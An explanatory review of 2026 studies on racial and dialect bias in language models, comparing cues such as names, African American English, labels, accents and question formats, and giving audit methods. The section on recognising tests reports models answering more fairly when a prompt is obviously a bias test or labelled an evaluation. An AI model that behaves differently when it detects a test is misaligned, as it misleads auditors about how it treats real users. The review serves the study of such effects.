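Newer language models often favour Black job applicants when names signal race, but models have recommended more convictions and death sentences for people who write in a dialect, African American English (AAE). Those experiments used different tasks, so the contrast could be due to the task, the racial cue or both. Two studies from 2026 asked the same models similar questions while changing the cue, and both found that the favoured group could change as a result.

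### What each cue carries besides race

Parents from different social classes choose different names, and names go in and out of fashion, so a first name hints at class and age as well as race. Using many names averages out the associations of any single name, but it doesn't separate race from class if the distinctively Black names suggest a lower income, on average, than the White ones.

Dialect changes the message itself. Someone who writes "I done had" instead of "I have had" may be Black, but the wording also changes the grammar and sounds less formal to many readers. An earlier conversation with the user changes even more, because it adds a topic, a mood and a lot of text.

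An explicit label such as "Black male" isolates race best, since little else in the prompt changes. But few people describe themselves to a chatbot this way, and a label may make the model more cautious, as Young and Matthews suspected in their study of pain treatment. The more realistic a cue is, the more it usually changes besides race, so testers have to trade realism against isolating race.

### One question, four cues

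Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared all four cues using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment the user had experienced was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race. They tested two small, openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

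In one health question, a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days asks whether to go to the doctor. The table shows how each cue signals that the user is Black.

| Cue | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note gives the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The question begins "I done had unexplained weight loss" |
| Earlier conversation | The question follows a chat about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power |
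| Label | A stored note describes the user as a Black male |

The names came from three lists, and the conversations came from two collections of real chats by Americans who had stated their race. Another model, GPT-5 nano, translated the questions into African American English, and a native speaker checked the translations.

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer:

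shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then calculated the correlation between the shifts that two cues produced across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means that both cues shift the same questions in the same direction and in proportion, while 0 means that the two sets of shifts have no linear relationship.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
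| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same racial group, different cues | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The last two rows show that the cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Answers to a Black user identified in a note were closer to those for a White user identified in a note than to those for a Black user who wrote in AAE.

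Part of this pattern comes from the design. Names and labels both appeared in a stored note, which may affect answers regardless of its content. Each question also appeared with 100 Black names from each list but in only one AAE version, so the dialect averages are noisier, which lowers their correlations. The models could also treat Black and White users unequally despite the 0.98 correlation. If a model recommended $2,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1.

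### How often the favoured group changed

To look for bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. When names or earlier conversations signalled race, the ratio was usually close to 1, meaning little or no gap. Dialect and explicit labels produced a gap more often.

Llama's legal advice was less favourable to Black users under every cue, though the size of the gap varied. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues produced more "yes" answers for Black users and others more for White users. A "yes" means the model judged that the law is on the user's side. This is good news for the user if it is correct, but a wrong "yes" could lead them into a dispute they will lose.

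Across three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave results in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. This happened for all three models when users asked about salaries.

The researchers also counted how often a single cue contradicted the direction that most cues gave in each combination. For race, this happened in 32.4% of cases. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations and earlier conversations in five, while names rarely did. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with only one cue would get the direction wrong in up to a third of cases. This assumes that the majority is right. If most of the cues signal race only weakly, the cue that disagrees with them may be more informative about race.

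### Two causes of the disagreement

The researchers tested two explanations. One is that some cues signal race to a model much more strongly than others. To test this, they gave the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts for which each model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
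|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | about 0% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | about 0% |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". If a model seldom connects a name with a race, an audit that finds equal treatment of Black and White names reveals little about how the model treats people it identifies as Black. The models may have recognised race more often than their answers showed, though, since many models tend to avoid guessing anyone's race.

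The other explanation is that cues change the language of the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Using earlier conversations as cues raised the grade level, while using AAE lowered it. The type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in grade level between prompts.

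A regression then estimated the separate effects of the race a cue was meant to signal, the race the model guessed, and the grade level of the cue's text. Grade level had a significant effect in all nine combinations. The guessed race had a significant effect in most of them, and in those cases its effect was larger than that of the intended race. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended $1,239 more in salary when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, and $254 less for each extra grade level. At that rate, a difference of five grade levels between two cues would change the recommended salary about as much as the model's guess about race.

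OLMo provides the clearest evidence that wording can matter by itself. It never predicted that a user writing in AAE was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Outcomes for users who wrote in AAE were 4% and 8% higher in two tasks and 8% lower in the third.

These two factors leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained. Tonneau and colleagues cite Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that the topic of an earlier conversation also influences the advice that follows. Another weakness of the dialect comparison is that it sets AAE against standard English, which people of every race use, so it has no equivalent of a distinctively White name.

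### The same traits judged by name and by dialect

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as angry, toxic or professional. In early 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. The two experiments, one with names and one with dialect, produced more than 4 million judgments.

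The names experiment used 211 short biographical texts and 200 first names associated with Black, White, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people. It paired texts that differed only in the name. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or worth hiring.

The preference for Black names in hiring tests exists alongside mildly negative judgements of character. When the person had a Black name, 18 of the 19 models more often judged them aggressive (by 1.2 percentage points on average) and gossipy (1.9 points). Eighteen also less often judged them warm (2.3 points) or self-disciplined (6 points). But all 19 more often judged them worth hiring, by 3.1 points.

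Other groups had their own mixture of advantages and penalties:

- With Asian names, people seemed more intelligent and creative to most models, but less confident, sociable and suited to leadership.
- Hispanic names raised ratings of intelligence, and also the chance that a model would describe the person as poor.
- Arab names made people seem lazier and more emotional to most models, yet gave them the largest advantage in hiring, at 7.6 points.
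- Most models rated all four minority groups as less self-disciplined than people with White names.

Most of these differences are small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, group and trait, only 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The shared direction of the differences across so many of the 19 models is stronger evidence, but their results are not independent. The models were trained on similar text and judged the same biographies and names, so an oddity in those materials could have affected them all. Some models also declined to answer many of the questions about negative traits.

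The dialect experiment found far larger effects. It used 35 pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. In 15 pairs the writer introduced themselves, and the other 20 were messages.

| Judgement | Change when the text was in AAE | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 77.4 points less often | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | 68.8 points less often | 19 of 19 |
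| Worth hiring | 30.5 points less often | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | 17.9 points less often | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | 14.8 points less often | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | 15.3 points more often | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | 9.1 points more often | 18 of 19 |

The same 19 models favoured Black people in hiring when a name signalled their race, but penalised them about ten times as strongly when dialect signalled it.

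Törnberg argues that nothing in the language itself justifies the ratings for tone and education, because AAE follows rules as consistent as those of standard English. One could partly defend the tone ratings on the grounds that "professional" describes a social convention, and many employers do regard standard English as more professional. This defence is much weaker for the ratings of intelligence or anger, because the two versions of each text expressed the same thoughts.

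The effects may differ in size in ordinary writing. Törnberg built the AAE texts by applying a list of known features, such as dropping "is" and using "ain't", and real writers may use fewer of them at once. Fifteen self-introductions are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about hiring.

### Why training might correct names but not dialect

Törnberg's explanation is that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see. This also fits Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Anyone can compare a model's ratings of "Emily" and "Lakisha" on the same résumé, but noticing a bias against dialect takes matched texts and some knowledge of linguistics. However, Törnberg did not test models before and after post-training.

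Post-training may add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, a second program that scores possible answers so that the language model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that reward models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in AAE, and often gave AAE lower scores than equivalent mainstream English. A language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid AAE in its own answers, but it would not necessarily learn to judge people who write in AAE more harshly.

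### Separating race from prestige

Most speakers of African American English (AAE) are Black, and many Americans look down on the dialect. Neither is true of standard American English, so comparing only these two varieties cannot show whether a model is responding to AAE's association with Black speakers or to its low status.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties to deal with this. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that they wrote 260 groups of sentences, with each sentence in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing more than half a million scores.

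In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains to Smith (2026) that the scores came from the probabilities the models assigned to words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible", much as in Hofmann's experiment.

Nigerian Standard English can help separate the effects of race and prestige, because it is a formal variety whose speakers are overwhelmingly Black. If models penalise African American English and Nigerian Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige is more likely to be the cause than race. If they penalise all three, the cause could be race, but it could also be prejudice against foreigners or unfamiliarity with Nigerian English. The study found that models attach different stereotypes to different varieties, which establishes a bias related to dialect but not its cause. Comparing the results for the two Nigerian varieties could reveal that cause.

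Orji attributes any difference in the models' responses to dialect alone, because the sentences mean the same thing. This is right, but it doesn't show which aspect of the dialect caused the difference, since a dialect combines grammar, formality and social associations. It also doesn't show that race was involved, because a model can respond to the wording without inferring the writer's race, as Tonneau and colleagues found with OLMo.

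### Accents

Some newer models take in recorded speech directly rather than a transcript, so they can respond to a speaker's accent even when the words are identical.

The effect seems to depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of English speakers with different first languages. Answers varied more by accent when the speaker wanted advice than when the model reviewed a job candidate, with average scores of 8.25 and 1.97 on the paper's measure of variation. These figures come from only 24 speakers, but the tasks ranked in the same order, and the models in a similar order, on a second set of recordings.

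Other tests found weaker effects. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the model LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful advice to people with southern British accents and its least helpful to people with Eastern European ones, a difference of 0.59 points. The largest difference between accents for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. The models were about equally polite to everyone. When a language model ranked the answers from best to worst, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English, although human raters were more sensitive to the differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) gave audio models multiple-choice questions and found that the order of the options affected their answers more than the speaker's accent or gender did.

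These accents indicate a speaker's country or first language more directly than race. Most Eastern Europeans are White, so a simple preference for White speakers cannot explain why LFM2-Audio gives them worse advice.

### Racial bias, language bias or both

Considerable evidence points to a general language bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), by Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, found that models penalise speakers of dialects that mark region rather than race. *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026) similarly found that four models gave shorter, less sophisticated and less formal responses to prompts with features that women use more often, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Signing the prompt with a woman's name made no difference.

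Hofmann and colleagues' tests suggested that a general bias against nonstandard English does not fully explain models' bias against African American English (AAE). A model could easily rate all informal text lower, and rate AAE lower still because of associations in its training data with the people who speak it.

Whether the model inferred her race may matter little to a Black applicant who loses a job because of her dialect, but it matters more in law. If the model infers that she is Black and scores her lower for it, that resembles disparate treatment. If it penalises informal English from anyone, the result is closer to disparate impact, and the employer would have to justify the rule. Standard English may be necessary for drafting legal letters, but it is hard to see why a warehouse job would require it.

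Making a model ignore race would not remove a penalty triggered by dialect itself. Field found that models process gendered wording in their early layers, where it is mixed with other features of the text and so is hard to remove afterwards. If models process dialect the same way, the kind of edit that Karvonen and Marks used to remove race from résumés may be less effective against it.

### What hiding names leaves behind

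Many employers remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. With a model that favours Black names but penalises AAE, this could make the racial gap larger. Suppose the effects in Törnberg's two experiments simply add up, and that 20% of Black applicants and no White applicants write in AAE. The Black applicants gain 3.1 points from their names and lose an average of 6.1 points (20% of 30.5) because of dialect:

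- With names: 3.1 − 6.1 = −3.0, a gap of 3 points in favour of White applicants
- Without names: 0 − 6.1 = −6.1, a gap of 6.1 points in favour of White applicants

The two effects would cancel out if about 10% of Black applicants wrote in AAE. The real share is probably lower for résumés, which most people write in formal English, and higher for chat interviews, voice messages and transcripts of speech. Hiding names is therefore safer when applicants supply facts than when they talk freely.

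An employer could have software translate every answer into standard English before scoring it. That would remove most of the dialect cue, but translation can change what a person meant, and applicants would be judged on words they didn't choose. Scoring specific facts, such as years of experience or the result of a work sample, avoids both problems when the job allows it. In her interview with Smith, Orji advises organisations to test a model on the dialects its users speak before they deploy it. Tonneau and colleagues would also have testers use several realistic cues and publish the result for each one instead of a single average.

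## How the question is asked: rating, ranking and visible tests

The form of a question can change the bias a test finds, even when every prompt signals race with a name. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had fourteen language models judge the same appeals for money in three ways. The models slightly favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same change in hiring, lending and emergency medicine and did not find it.

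### One appeal in three formats

Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, modelled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each appeared with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names of both sexes, for a total of 600. In an earlier survey, people had rated the 40 names as sounding similarly competent and hardworking, so a difference between groups is more likely to reflect race than some other impression the names give.

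In one rent appeal, the writer has damaged their car in an accident, can't get to most of their shifts and is two months behind on rent. The table shows this appeal in each format, with invented answers.

| Format | Text in the prompt | Instruction | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The appeal, from Aisha Washington | Give it a priority from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) | 4 |
| Ranking | The same appeal four times, from Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim | Rank the four from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest) | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
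| Division | The same four appeals | Divide $10,000 among them | $2,500 each |

The ranking and division prompts in the table are transparent tests because only the names differ. In the disguised version, the four people have different stories about falling behind on rent. Lukk rotated the stories among the racial groups across many prompts, so no group had the most moving story more often than another.

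### Rating against ranking

| Compared with White claimants | Rated one at a time | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | Favours Black claimants by 0.09 points | No difference detected |
| Hispanic claimants | Favours Hispanic claimants by 0.06 points | Favours White claimants by 0.044 positions (not significant) |
| Asian claimants | Favours Asian claimants by 0.05 points | Favours White claimants by 0.067 positions |

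The direction of the gap clearly changed only for Asian claimants. Black claimants lost their advantage in the ranking format but did not fall behind. All of these gaps are small. The largest rating gap is equivalent to giving Black claimants one extra point in 9 out of 100 appeals, and the largest ranking gap is equivalent to placing Asian claimants one position further behind White claimants in about one list in fifteen.

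Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits of language models disagree, but they can't be the whole explanation. Gaebler and colleagues found a bias in favour of minority applicants, while Salinas and colleagues found one against people with Black names, even though both studies had the models assess one person at a time.

Changing the question format doesn't always change which groups a model favours. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle signs of ethnicity. Chinese and White candidates were generally favoured over Indian and Malay candidates, whether the models compared two résumés directly or scored them and drew up a shortlist.

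### Equal shares in a visible test

When the four appeals differed only in the name, nearly every model gave each person $2,500. The median model split the money equally in 100% of these transparent race prompts, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The clearest exception was Grok 4.20, which split it equally in about a third of the transparent prompts. When the appeals instead differed only in the reason the person needed help, the median model split the money equally just 3% of the time.

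The average racial gap was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones, or about 1.4% and 5% of an equal share. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, regardless of which group each model favoured. A model that gave Black claimants $121 more than White claimants would count the same as one that gave them $121 less, so the increase does not mean that disguised tests revealed a larger penalty for minorities.

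Chance also inflates an average of this kind, because random gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose the difference between a Black and a White claimant's award varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of $1,000, for reasons unrelated to race. Over the 120 disguised race prompts that each model received, the standard error would be $1,000 / √120 = $91. An unbiased model would show an average gap of about $73 in one direction or the other. Transparent tests have little of this noise because most of the awards are identical. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise, but noise does not explain why equal splitting nearly disappeared.

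Blame affected the awards far more than race did. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had caused it through an ordinary mistake, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drink-driving. Mentioning that people in the last group had since sought treatment raised their awards by an average of $795, although Grok's increase of $3,508 pulled that average up.

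### Jobs, loans and emergency patients

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with the same 40 names. They used 12 invented profiles each of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in lists of four. Including follow-up tests, the researchers sent the models 40,726 requests.

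The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people separately with White people, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The ratings still slightly favoured Black people, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the gap that Lukk found. Each of these gaps would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level if tested on its own. In triage the gap was close to zero. Yes-or-no hiring decisions favoured White applicants by 0.2 percentage points, which was also consistent with no difference.

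The researchers later added four times as many disguised lists to the hiring rankings to measure the gap more precisely. The combined gap was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants, with a 95% interval from 0.044 in favour of White applicants to 0.060 in favour of Black applicants. An equivalence test, which checks whether a gap is smaller than a chosen limit, ruled out a gap as large as the 0.067 positions in Lukk's study. The lending and triage rankings were much less precise and could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.13 and 0.23 positions respectively, so they could easily have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

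This is strong evidence that ranking does not generally turn a small advantage for Black people into a penalty. It is weaker evidence against Lukk's own result, which found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black claimants. The main test and the precise hiring estimate both compared Black applicants with White ones, and Vohra and Ravikiran's published estimates for Asian applicants are too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

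The ranking tasks also differed. Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, arguing that a forced order among identical applications is arbitrary. Lukk's models sometimes gave tied ranks anyway, and including these invalid answers barely changed the result. Allowing ties probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the newer models did not give ties in the disguised lists, and the penalty for Asian claimants in Lukk's data was larger in disguised lists than in transparent ones.

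The quality of the candidates may matter more. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists mixed strong and weak profiles, while Lukk wrote stories meant to be interchangeable. A slight preference for a name is more likely to change the order when the candidates are close. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. The gaps were in the same directions as before, favouring Black claimants in ratings and White claimants over Asian ones in rankings, but neither was statistically significant. This hints that something about the appeals produced Lukk's result, but doesn't identify what.

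One of their follow-up tests shows how easily an audit can create a racial gap by accident. A scheduling error put Black names on weaker applications, so Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by about 0.3 points relative to White applicants' when the researchers reworded the hiring instructions. When they compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

Both studies switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, but many companies leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, Black job applicants' advantage in ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

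### Position in the list

A candidate's place in the prompt affected the rankings at least as clearly as race did. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists, the candidate listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher than otherwise expected. This difference of 0.094 standard deviations was about twice the largest demographic gap in the rankings (0.049), but the estimates are too imprecise to show that order has the larger effect.

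Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. When the candidates were a man and a woman and being chosen was a benefit, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. Longer lists can strengthen this preference for earlier options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers moved further towards the start of the list as options were added, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

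An order effect can produce a racial gap in a model whose choices don't depend on race. Suppose the first of two candidates wins 57.2% of the time. If White candidates come first in 60% of pairs, perhaps because the employer sorts by surname, they will win more often than the candidates they are paired with.

- White candidates win: 0.6 × 57.2% + 0.4 × 42.8% = 51.4%
- Black candidates win: 0.4 × 57.2% + 0.6 × 42.8% = 48.6%

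The result favours White candidates by almost 3 points. Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the groups through every position. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and have a person review any pair that gets conflicting answers.

### Benefits and harms

Rozado also tested whether a model's preference depends on what happens to the person it chooses. The test covered 12 kinds of decision in which being chosen was good for the person, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and 12 in which it was bad, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the demographic labels swapped the second time, so neither group had better documents overall.

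Overall, when being chosen was a benefit, the models chose White candidates very slightly less often than others, but most individual models showed no significant difference. The gap disappeared when the prompts gave names without stating ethnicity. When being chosen was a harm, no model showed a significant racial difference.

The contrast was clearer for gender. Models chose women for 56.4% of the benefits and 48.7% of the harms. A model that favoured women equally in both kinds of decision should have chosen them for many fewer of the harms. One possible reason is that post-training focuses more on fair access to opportunities than on fair punishment, but Rozado did not test this. The documents also differed, since a report on a possible promotion contains different facts from a report on a possible layoff. A cleaner test would use the same two employee reviews in two prompts, one asking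 whom to keep and the other asking whom to dismiss.

### Place, year and price

Details that have nothing to do with a person's merits can also change an answer. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) asked models which of three statements, one of them a stereotype, most people would consider typical. Of the six models given the most detailed test, four chose the stereotype significantly more often when the question was set in 1990 instead of 2030, by 5 to 9 percentage points. The abstract, however, gives this result for every model tested. Five of the six chose the stereotype more often when the question was presented as gossip.

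These answers are a poor measure of prejudice, because a model may be right that stereotypes were more widely accepted in 1990. The researchers' small experiments with decisions test for prejudice more directly. In one, Claude Haiku chose among three loan applicants with similar finances. It always chose Mueller, who was linked to a Lutheran church, when the setting was California in 1970, and always chose Patel, who was linked to a Hindu temple, when it was Dearborn, Michigan, in 2024. Changing the setting was enough to change which applicant the model favoured, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model was responding to the names or the religions, or to the place or the year.

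Adding a relevant number to a question can nearly remove a racial gap. Salinas and colleagues, whose main results came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, asked each question at three levels of detail. When a user wanted to buy a bicycle and gave only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested a much lower opening offer to sellers with Black names. Adding the make and model narrowed the gap, and adding a market value of $500 made the offers almost identical.

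Descriptive detail was less reliable than a price at reducing bias. For a house, adding the size and location created a racial gap that did not appear without them. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A description can give a model more to base a stereotype on, whereas a price leaves little to guess.

This may be one reason questions about money reveal biases that other questions don't. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Sorokovikova and colleagues found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions and the most pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice.

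However, a number given to the model can itself reflect bias. In the hiring questions, Salinas and colleagues supplied the applicant's previous salary. If earlier employers underpaid a Black applicant, a model that relies on that salary will repeat the underpayment. An employer can avoid this by giving the model the pay range for the job instead.

### Recognising a test

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models could identify a ranking prompt as a bias test. In a new session, they showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what it was for. Some versions of the question listed possible purposes, and others were open-ended. The table gives the share of answers that described the prompt as a test of fairness or bias.

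| Profiles in the prompt | What the names or details signalled | From a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | Different hobbies or neighbourhoods, one racial group | 100% | 89% |
| Different | Four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different | One racial group | 74% | 5% |

The last row checks the method using prompts that contained no racial comparison. Models still picked "fairness test" from the list 74% of the time, so the list must have suggested the answer. The open question is a better guide, and by that measure models nearly always recognise a transparent test but seldom a disguised one.

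Models seem to recognise a test when the text is identical, whatever else varies. They also ranked all the profiles equally in every list of otherwise identical profiles, including lists where only a hobby differed. They may have done this because they recognised a test, or only because they followed an instruction allowing equal ranks for equal applications. Recognition and identical text always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

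There is better evidence that knowing about a test can change a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values distort their answers in a task about donations, which did not involve race. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of the models tested. The same could happen with racial bias, though such a sentence may also work as a request to be careful.

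Lukk considers two other explanations for the equal shares of money. Transparent prompts may resemble bias tests from the models' training, so the models give the answer they learned without working out the prompt's purpose. Or the models may be applying the sound principle that people with the same need deserve the same help. But if the models always applied that principle, race should not affect the awards when the stories differ either.

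Equal answers in an obvious test are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment in ordinary use. Recruiters don't receive four copies of one résumé under four names, and a model could rank identical résumés equally but still prefer White applicants when the résumés differ. Sun and colleagues similarly found that their simulated jurors' bias disappeared when the jurors saw two transcripts that differed only in the defendant's race.

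The objection applies less to paired audits that show a model one copy at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with fourteen hiring models. Nothing in the prompt reveals that a matching copy exists. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about prompts with a single profile, none of the models' open-ended answers described a bias test. Stating the person's race outright might make the test's purpose easier to guess.

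### Associations behind neutral answers

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by measuring associations instead of opinions. They borrow from the Implicit Association Test, in which people press keys to sort words and faces as fast as they can. Many people, including people who sincerely support equality, are quicker when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words rather than pleasant ones.

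Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for eight language models. GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to say which of two people was at fault, it said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of 16 pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. They scored the answers like this:

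score = (unpleasant words paired with "black" / all words paired with "black") + (pleasant words paired with "white" / all words paired with "white") − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum. In the paper's example, GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant words with "white", which gives a score of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. If it had paired five of the eight words in each set that way, the score would have been 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 0.25.

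The colour words exaggerate the racial association because "black" and "white" have bad and good meanings unrelated to people. When names replaced the colours, the association was weaker for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones.

Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. Its answers were less biased when it wrote only one profile and answered yes or no.

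This is compatible with Lukk's transparent tests, where direct comparison produced equal treatment. Lukk's models could split the money equally, while GPT-4 had to give one candidate the lower-status job. A forced choice can reveal a preference too weak to affect most decisions, so its results are a poor estimate of how often real applicants would lose out.

GPT-4's associations also predicted its decisions, but the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in ten models. Models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical tasks, and race produced the strongest associations.

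Reasoning before answering weakens these associations in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Developer | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | 0.59 | 0.18 |
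| Google | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The association between race and guilt fell the most. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may have contributed. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction from reasoning. The kind of reasoning may matter, because Meta's model had no built-in reasoning and was only told to think step by step.

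In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured models' effort by counting the reasoning tokens each one used to reach an answer. In the race tests, some prompts told the models to sort White names as pleasant and Black names as unpleasant, and others told them to do the reverse. The researchers measured effort rather than answers because the instructions fixed the correct answer.

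Four of the five models used more reasoning tokens for pairings that went against the stereotype in at least two of the three race tests. Over all ten tests, which also covered subjects such as gender and age, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens for these pairings. On race, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used about 50 more tokens for the stereotyped pairings. It also refused 21% of all requests, mostly those that asked for a stereotyped pairing, while o3-mini mostly refused those that went against the stereotype.

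Claude named the Implicit Association Test in its reasoning in 16% of its answers, so a model may recognise even an indirect test. Recognition does not easily explain the results, however, because Claude named the test more often when the pairings went against the stereotype, and it used less reasoning on those pairings.

Needing extra reasoning is not the same as treating groups unequally. The models also needed more reasoning to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant. Even a strong association does not determine which group a decision will favour. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 was among the models that linked "black" with unpleasant words, but when Gaebler and colleagues audited it, it rated teaching applications with Black names higher than otherwise identical ones with White names.

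## Measuring whether bias differs between situations

Audits of a single language model often find different racial gaps in different situations, such as hiring and lending. Each gap is an estimate with some error, so two gaps can differ by chance even if race has the same effect in both situations. To show that a bias depends on the situation, a researcher has to test the difference between the gaps directly.

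### Setting up the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's racial gap differs between job interviews and small loans. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write many different cases for each situation, and choose the main comparison before seeing any results.
2. Define the outcome so that a higher rate is better for the person, such as more interviews or more approved loans.
3. Give each case several Black names and several White names, and use the same names in both situations. A test of dialect or labels likewise needs several versions of the cue.
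4. Run every prompt several times, in separate sessions and in random order.
5. Calculate the gap within each case, then average over the cases to get the gap for each situation.
6. Subtract one situation's gap from the other's, and test whether the result differs from zero.

The number of cases matters more than the number of runs. If the only hiring case describes a strong applicant and the only loan case a doubtful one, the gaps may differ for that reason alone. Having few cases also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Young and Matthews used six of their own cases in part of their pain audit. An unbiased model would produce six gaps favouring the same group 2 times in 64, or 3.1% of the time, and extra runs could not give stronger evidence than that by this method.

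Several names are necessary because a single name can create a false gap. In the same audit, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's when only names signalled identity. Almost all of the gap came from one of the two White men's names. The model rated pain 0.13 points lower for "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 points lower for "Todd Walsh".

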